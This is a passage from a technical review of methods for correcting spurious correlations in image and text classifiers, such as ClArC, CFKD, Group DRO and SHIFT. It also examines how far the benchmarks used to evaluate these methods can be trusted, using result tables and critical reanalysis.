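| Blond (CelebA) | Hair colour | Gender |
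| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four. In the *symmetric* version, the attribute matches the label in 98% of the images of each class, so there are two minority groups with 1% of the images each. In the *asymmetric* version, one class is split evenly between the attribute's values and the other is split 98 to 2, so there is only one minority group. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group has eight training and two validation images. The test sets are much larger. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in all.

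For each dataset version, they trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every correction to it. Besides P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, they tested Group DRO, last-layer retraining and *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). CFKD alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, for example because only the watermark became bolder, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. These added images contradict the correlation. CFKD needs no group labels.

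The next table gives average-group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the methods that need group labels had the true ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
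| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
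| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

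CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC had the highest on two. The ranking depends on the metric. P-ClArC beats Group DRO by 3.9 points on mean average-group accuracy but trails it by half a point on mean worst-group accuracy.

On symmetric Squares, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 50.3%, which is 13 points higher than P-ClArC's but about what random guessing would score on two classes. Group DRO gained accuracy on the minority groups by losing accuracy on the majority groups. In 17 of the 45 corrected cases in the table, worst-group accuracy stayed below 50%.

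Together, the two metrics limit how much a network can rely on the background, and how little. P-ClArC's accuracies on the four groups of symmetric Squares add up to 314.4%. Its worst group has 37.3%, and no group can exceed 100%, so the other group with the same label must have at least 77.1%. Changing the background would therefore still flip at least 39.8% of predictions for that label. CFKD's four error rates add up to 22%, so the flip rate can't exceed 22% for either label.

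### Two validation images per minority group

Delzer and Bender chose settings and stopping points by average-group accuracy on validation data for every method except CFKD. For CFKD, they used the share of altered images that the teacher agreed had changed class. When a minority group has two images, each image accounts for 12.5 points of average-group accuracy, and in the symmetric versions four images determine half the score.

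A model that is right on half of all minority images has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four minority images right. The search for P-ClArC covered 156 combinations: 13 positions in the network, two classes for estimating the direction, two ways of calculating it and three ways of summarizing the activations. If every combination produced a model with this accuracy and their errors were independent, about ten would look perfect on the minority groups. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had few settings to tune, so their searches were less likely to produce a perfect score by chance.

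On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the test set when it acted on the sixth layer, but validation accuracy was highest when it acted on the first layer. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, but it would have scored 81.1% with another way of calculating the direction and all other settings the same.

The tuning also affected the threshold shift. In datasets where neither value of the attribute is naturally the "clean" one, the researchers tuned which value to treat as clean, and this choice sets the reference point. In the symmetric versions, the data's mean lies halfway between the two attribute values, so either choice shifts a linear score by a constant equal to half of the attribute's effect on it, but in opposite directions. In the asymmetric versions, the shift is 26% of that effect with one choice and 74% with the other. The search could therefore favour a direction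 partly because its shift happened to suit the validation images. The researchers also fine-tuned the layers after the projection, which could change the final threshold again.

### Inferred groups

The researchers repeated the comparison with group labels from *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which makes heatmaps of the image regions or internal features behind each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand.

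The labels were nearly perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged there. On Blond, the analysis often sorted people by the colour of the background instead of by gender, and the researchers gave up on both versions. They obtained results for five datasets:

| Dataset | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
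| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

(The text of the study says that it omitted symmetric Smiling, but the tables show that it omitted the asymmetric version.)

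Worst-group accuracy was usually lower with inferred labels than with true labels. On symmetric Squares, however, RR-ClArC's was 21.6 points higher with inferred labels. On asymmetric Squares, P-ClArC's was 30.8 points lower, although at least 98% of the labels in every inferred group were correct. Label errors can hardly explain either difference, which suggests that the whole procedure was noisy. Because each dataset had only one starting network, differences between methods smaller than these are weak evidence that one is better.

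### Switching off features in a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed many narrow features instead of one direction. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often tell what such a feature responds to. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy on its training data.
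2. Inspect the texts that activate each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

They tested SHIFT on short biographies, training a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The first step identified 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They made the correction without labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

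The test data had equal numbers of all four groups. "Gender accuracy" is the share of correct guesses about gender if we read every answer "professor" as male and every answer "nurse" as female. With profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ in percent, the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting biographies are

$$A_{\text{al}}=P+G-50,\qquad A_{\text{con}}=P-G+50.$$

The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

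| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Neurons chosen with test groups | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
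| Features chosen with test groups | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The concept bottleneck classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concepts. For the two rows "chosen with test groups", the researchers removed the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. Removing neurons worked much less well than removing features, apparently because each neuron mixes several kinds of information.

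SHIFT's results are strong evidence that the network came to rely less on gender. The accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting biographies fell from 74.8 points to 8.0, and to 4.0 after further training. If a biography with its gender changed is typical of the other group, changing the gender would originally have flipped at least 74.8% of predictions on average. That share fell to at most 23% after SHIFT and at most 13.8% after further training.

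Gender accuracy alone would be less convincing. It is 50% when the classifier ignores gender, but also when the classifier is more accurate for men than for women by the same amount among both professors and nurses, because the two gaps cancel out. Some gender information may also remain after the removal, since the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

The worst-group figures also fit the effect the projection formula predicts. The original classifier did about equally badly on both conflicting groups. After SHIFT, its accuracy was 76% on one and, by calculation, 93% on the other. Setting a feature that is never negative to zero puts it below its usual mean, so removing 55 such features could easily have shifted the classifier's scores towards one profession. Further training narrowed the gap to 89% against 93%, so it may have corrected the threshold as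 well as repairing any damage to the core features.

(The figures for features chosen with the test groups can't all be right if the groups are equal in size. With 84.2% accuracy on conflicting biographies, neither conflicting group could be below 68.4%, and the aligned groups must be more accurate still.)

Later papers have built on the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that replacing general autoencoders with specialized ones raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5% and lowered gender accuracy. But it chose the features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, so it loses SHIFT's advantage of not needing such data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores the autoencoders themselves by accuracy on balanced data after the removal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a faster way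 of finding the features in three language models. Gender accuracy stayed near 50%, and worst-group accuracy was at least as high as with the other methods, except training on balanced data.

### Three comparisons for an edited network

Retuning the threshold of the uncorrected model shows how much of the gain is possible without an edit. Neither Delzer and Bender nor Marks and colleagues report this comparison, but the published figures are enough to work out the answer for SHIFT. Moving the threshold to classify more male nurses correctly would misclassify more female professors, and both groups started at about 25% accuracy, so no shared threshold could have raised worst-group accuracy noticeably above that.

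In Delzer and Bender's datasets, whether moving the decision threshold could help depends on whether the correlation is symmetric. For an ideal classifier, the symmetric correlation pushes both minority groups towards the wrong answer by 3.9 in log-odds, so moving a shared threshold can't help. In the asymmetric version, the largest push is 3.2 and the opposing one is 0.7, so moving the threshold could bring both to 1.9. The missing comparison therefore matters most for the asymmetric results.

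Removing a random direction tests whether the effect is specific to the attribute. The random edit should change the activations as much as the real one does, which may require removing several directions, because a single random direction among hundreds usually carries very little of the variation. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used a random vector as a control for P-ClArC on coloured digits. Delzer and Bender did not report such a control, and the March 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* does not compare SHIFT with the removal of random features.

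In the 2019 paper, the researchers also controlled for further training when they tested *A-ClArC*, a related method that adds the artifact to activations during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a second network in the same way without the artifact, then compared the two networks on images that all contained it. For some artifacts, the corrected network did much better. When they tested the networks by adding the artifact as a direction in the activations instead of in the image, they used the same direction as in the correction. They acknowledge that this test shows insensitivity to the real artifact only if the direction represents it correctly.

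Refitting the last layer on balanced data shows whether the network's features needed editing. For SHIFT, a similar comparison is the classifier trained on balanced biographies, whose worst-group accuracy was only 2.9 points higher than SHIFT's after further training. Delzer and Bender did refit the last layer, but for most datasets they had just eight images per group, all from the original training set. The network usually classified all 32 images correctly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, refitting raised average-group accuracy by 10.2 points, more than either P-ClArC or RR-ClArC did.

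One paper suggests that changing the last layer may come too late in the network to correct simple attributes such as background brightness. But in its experiments, CFKD also fine-tuned only the last layer, and it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, where ordinary refitting reached 52.1%. The features must therefore already have contained enough information about the small square. CFKD had far more images that contradicted the correlation than the other methods did, and only CFKD had a teacher network trained on balanced data.

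## Do benchmarks agree on which corrections work?

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the best correction varied by dataset. The most widely used benchmarks disagree too. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) calculates how strongly results on different benchmarks correlate, using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for about 20 methods. If the same methods did well on every benchmark, the correlations would be close to 1.

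Methods' results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their results on CelebA, and negatively with their results on NICO++. NICO++ contains photographs of animals, plants and objects in six settings, such as grass, rock or dim light, and the setting is the spurious attribute. Deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds, came second to last on NICO++.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods, three of them scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. All three scores are multiples of 1/45, as we would expect if the worst group had 15 test images and each score was a mean over three runs. If so, each score differs from the next by one image in one run, and the standard error of a single run is about 12 percentage points.

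The order on Waterbirds isn't stable either. In the new runs, LISA came first with 87.0%, ahead of group reweighting (86.7%), resampling (85.6%) and Group DRO (84.8%). These differences are too small to rank the four methods reliably on the Waterbirds test set.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

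- **ERM failure:** ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy over the groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods receive different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees most with benchmarks that test something similar.

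The third requirement needs a measure of what a benchmark tests. Mutual information between label and attribute is not enough, because it ignores how easily a network can detect the attribute and the core feature. Bell and colleagues therefore train two copies of the same network. One uses ERM, and the other weights each training example by the inverse of its group's size, which removes the correlation. They then compare how well the two models explain the correct labels $Y_{\text{worst}}$ of the worst group's test images $X_{\text{worst}}$:

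$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

The published values of $K$ are presumably averages per image. Taken literally, the probabilities are joint probabilities for all images in the group, and a $K$ of 1.32 for the hundreds of images in a Waterbirds group would then mean that the models were almost identical. If the values are per-image averages and use natural logarithms, the reweighted model's typical probability for the correct label is 10.9 times ERM's on CelebA ($K=2.39$), 3.7 times ERM's on Waterbirds ($K=1.32$), and 14% lower than ERM's on MultiNLI ($K=-0.15$).

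To assess convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plot each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. The table shows how fast agreement falls as that difference grows. On Waterbirds, for example, the correlation drops by 0.41 per unit.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure, points | Discriminative power, points | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
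| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

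Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and has the same $K$. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with continent as the attribute. They conclude that ImageNetBG, which tests image classifiers on varied backgrounds, fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third.

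The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful. Bell and colleagues say that $K$ is not comparable between image and text networks, but CivilComments is the only other text benchmark. A slope requires at least two points, so MultiNLI's score must rest on comparisons with image benchmarks. Its negative $K$ may also reflect reweighting more than the dataset. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO helped on MultiNLI but sampling the groups equally did not.

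### How much of $K$ comes from class imbalance?

Bell and colleagues interpret $K$ as how much harder the spurious correlation makes a task. But weighting all groups equally also balances the classes, so the reweighted model may do better on the worst group only because it predicts the rare class more often.

The two invented bird datasets from the discussion of class imbalance show how large this effect can be. For a classifier that makes the best use of the background and the measurement of the bird, $K$ would be:

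| Dataset | $K$ |
|---|---|
| Class imbalance, no correlation | 0.8 |
| Strong correlation, equal classes | 1.9 |
| Class imbalance, no correlation, bird types twice as far apart | 0.1 |

Class imbalance alone can therefore give the same $K$ as Colored MNIST. The effect almost disappears when the birds are easy to recognise, because class frequencies matter only in doubtful cases.

CheXpert, a real dataset, has a $K$ of 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, even though its label is almost independent of the recorded attribute. The high $K$ probably comes from class imbalance, since class resampling alone produced a large gain on CheXpert in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. CheXpert also meets all three requirements, so meeting them doesn't show that a benchmark tests for a spurious correlation.

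Tests on altered datasets partly answer the objection. Bell and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often, while keeping the class sizes the same. $K$ rose with the correlation and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, so it does depend on the spurious attribute. $K$ also rose when they added noise to the birds, but this result is ambiguous because a network with less information about the bird will also rely more on the class frequencies.

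Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but a linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance. The $K$ for Animals vs. Plants was 0.22, so the group sizes alone don't produce a $K$ of 1.32. However, animals and plants may be easier to tell apart than the two kinds of bird, which would also reduce the effect of class imbalance.

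Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave nearly the same values of $K$, with a correlation of 0.97 across all the datasets and their altered versions. Changing the learning rate and batch size also had little effect on the values. But Group DRO, like reweighting, can favour a rare class, so this agreement doesn't rule out class imbalance as a cause. None of the checks varied only the class sizes. Using a class-balanced model instead of ERM in the denominator would cancel most of the class effect.

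$K$ depends on the models' confidence as well as on whether their answers are correct. If ERM gives the correct label a probability of 1% and the reweighted model gives it 10%, both models are wrong, but the image still adds 2.3 to the average.

### Test data that leave the shortcut useful

A different objection concerns benchmarks for *domain generalization*, which train a model on data from some sources, such as several hospitals, and test it on data from another. On many of these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on the new source. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" and have often taken it as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

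Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test data are at fault. If the spurious correlation still holds at the new source, using it improves a model's accuracy. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it can't show whether a model relies on the spurious attribute. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is reliable only if the correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data.

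The bird measurement shows how much weaker it is. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and the classes are equal in size. The table compares the best classifier for these data with one that ignores the background.

| Test images with a matching background | Uses the background | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 84.1% |
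| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 38.6% | 84.1% |

The classifier that uses the background scores higher as long as more than about 77% of the test images have matching backgrounds. A fall in the correlation from 95% to 80% would look like a shift between two sources, but that classifier would still score higher on the test.

In one version of Colored MNIST, colour and label are positively correlated in two domains and have a −90% correlation in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains but did poorly in the third.

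Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients, but a test set from another hospital might not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs had tubes too.

Question answering has the same problem. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared question-answering models' results on new datasets with the models' reliance on known shortcuts. Some of these datasets gave a worse estimate of robustness than a test on data like the training data, partly because they contained the same shortcuts as that data.

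Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading domain-generalization datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, a positive correlation across models between accuracy in and out of distribution. They recommend preferring benchmarks without it. But this correlation doesn't prove that a test is harmless. In the linear model of worst-group error, stronger evidence from the bird raises accuracy on both the usual and the unusual background, while the background's effect on the score stays the same. Models that differed only in the strength of the bird evidence would therefore show a positive correlation even though they all relied on the background.

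The misspecification argument also applies less to worst-group accuracy than to pooled accuracy, because worst-group accuracy includes the groups in which the attribute is misleading, however rare they are in the test set. This holds only for the recorded attribute.

### Failing subsets in pooled test data

Where nobody has recorded the attribute, a pooled test can hide many examples on which the shortcut does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search for such examples, called OODSelect:

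1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training sources.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same sources.
3. Record which examples from the new source each model classifies correctly.
4. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy from step 2.
5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

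The table lists the largest subsets found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. On these subsets, models that did better on the training sources tended to do worse.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
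| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for all the test data and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000.

The search looks for a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds, but the controls make the result more informative. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search didn't just collect difficult images. The result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used different families of networks. The X-ray subset didn't consist mainly of one class either, since 39% of its images had no finding, compared with 38% of all the test images.

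Wrong labels could still contribute, because a better model is more likely to recognise what a mislabelled image really shows and be marked wrong for it. Label errors can hardly account for most of 55,000 X-rays, but they could matter in a subset of 250 sketches.

Identifying the shortcut is harder than finding the subset. The category "Pleural Other" made up 68% of the X-ray subset and 61% of the full test set, a modest difference that doesn't show which feature misled the models. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation that holds across all the data can still harm the people in the affected subset, in reply to the view that such a correlation is not spurious. Under this report's definition, a correlation can be spurious even if it helps on average.

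### Larger models on CelebA and UrbanCars

Disagreement between benchmarks also affects the choice of a pretrained model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without training them on the benchmarks. For CelebA, each model matched each portrait to the closest description, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and with worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

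| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. The larger network did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, and the average gain across all 26 was 2.6 points. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, though the UrbanCars results were split almost evenly between gains and losses. The 0.48 for CelebA therefore probably reflects other differences between large and small models.

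The best training data also depended on the benchmark. Models trained on the DFN-5B dataset had the highest mean worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 86.2%. Those trained on DFNDR-2B had the highest on UrbanCars, 78.7%, but reached only 78.0% on CelebA.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weaker trends on UrbanCars to its two shortcuts. Comparing UrbanCars with CelebA can't establish this, because UrbanCars also has a different task, artificial images and different text descriptions, which help to set the decision threshold. One model with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars, well below the 50% expected by chance. The shortcuts could explain this score, but so could a strong preference for one type of car.

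### What a gain on one dataset predicts for another

Bell and colleagues tested whether $K$ can help someone choose a correction for a new dataset. They treated each of eight datasets in turn as the new one and compared three ways of choosing. The first was to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The second was to take the best over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling. The third was to take the winner on the benchmark whose $K$ was closest to the new dataset's.

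Choosing the correction that won on the benchmark with the closest $K$ was best or joint best on five of the eight datasets. But averaged over all eight, this approach had a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for Group DRO and 72.3% for resampling. It lost its advantage mainly on MetaShift, where it meant using LISA, which scored 7.7 points below resampling. Similarity in $K$ is therefore a weak guide to which correction will work, perhaps because datasets can have the same $K$ for different reasons.

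Corrections rank slightly differently on Waterbirds and Citybirds, even though the two benchmarks differ only in their backgrounds. Group reweighting scored highest on Citybirds, at 90.5%, and came within 0.3 points of the best score on Waterbirds. LISA scored highest on Waterbirds but got 88.5% on Citybirds. A large gain on one benchmark is good evidence that a method will help on the other, but a lead of one or two points over another correction is not good evidence that the method will also lead on the other benchmark.

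A gain on Waterbirds is much weaker evidence that a method will work on CheXpert, where the main problem is a rare class, or on NICO++, whose $K$ of −0.47 suggests that reweighting the groups doesn't help its worst group. The methods that did well most consistently across the benchmarks were group reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. All four can counteract class imbalance as well as a spurious correlation, so each can succeed on two datasets while reducing reliance on the spurious attribute in only one.
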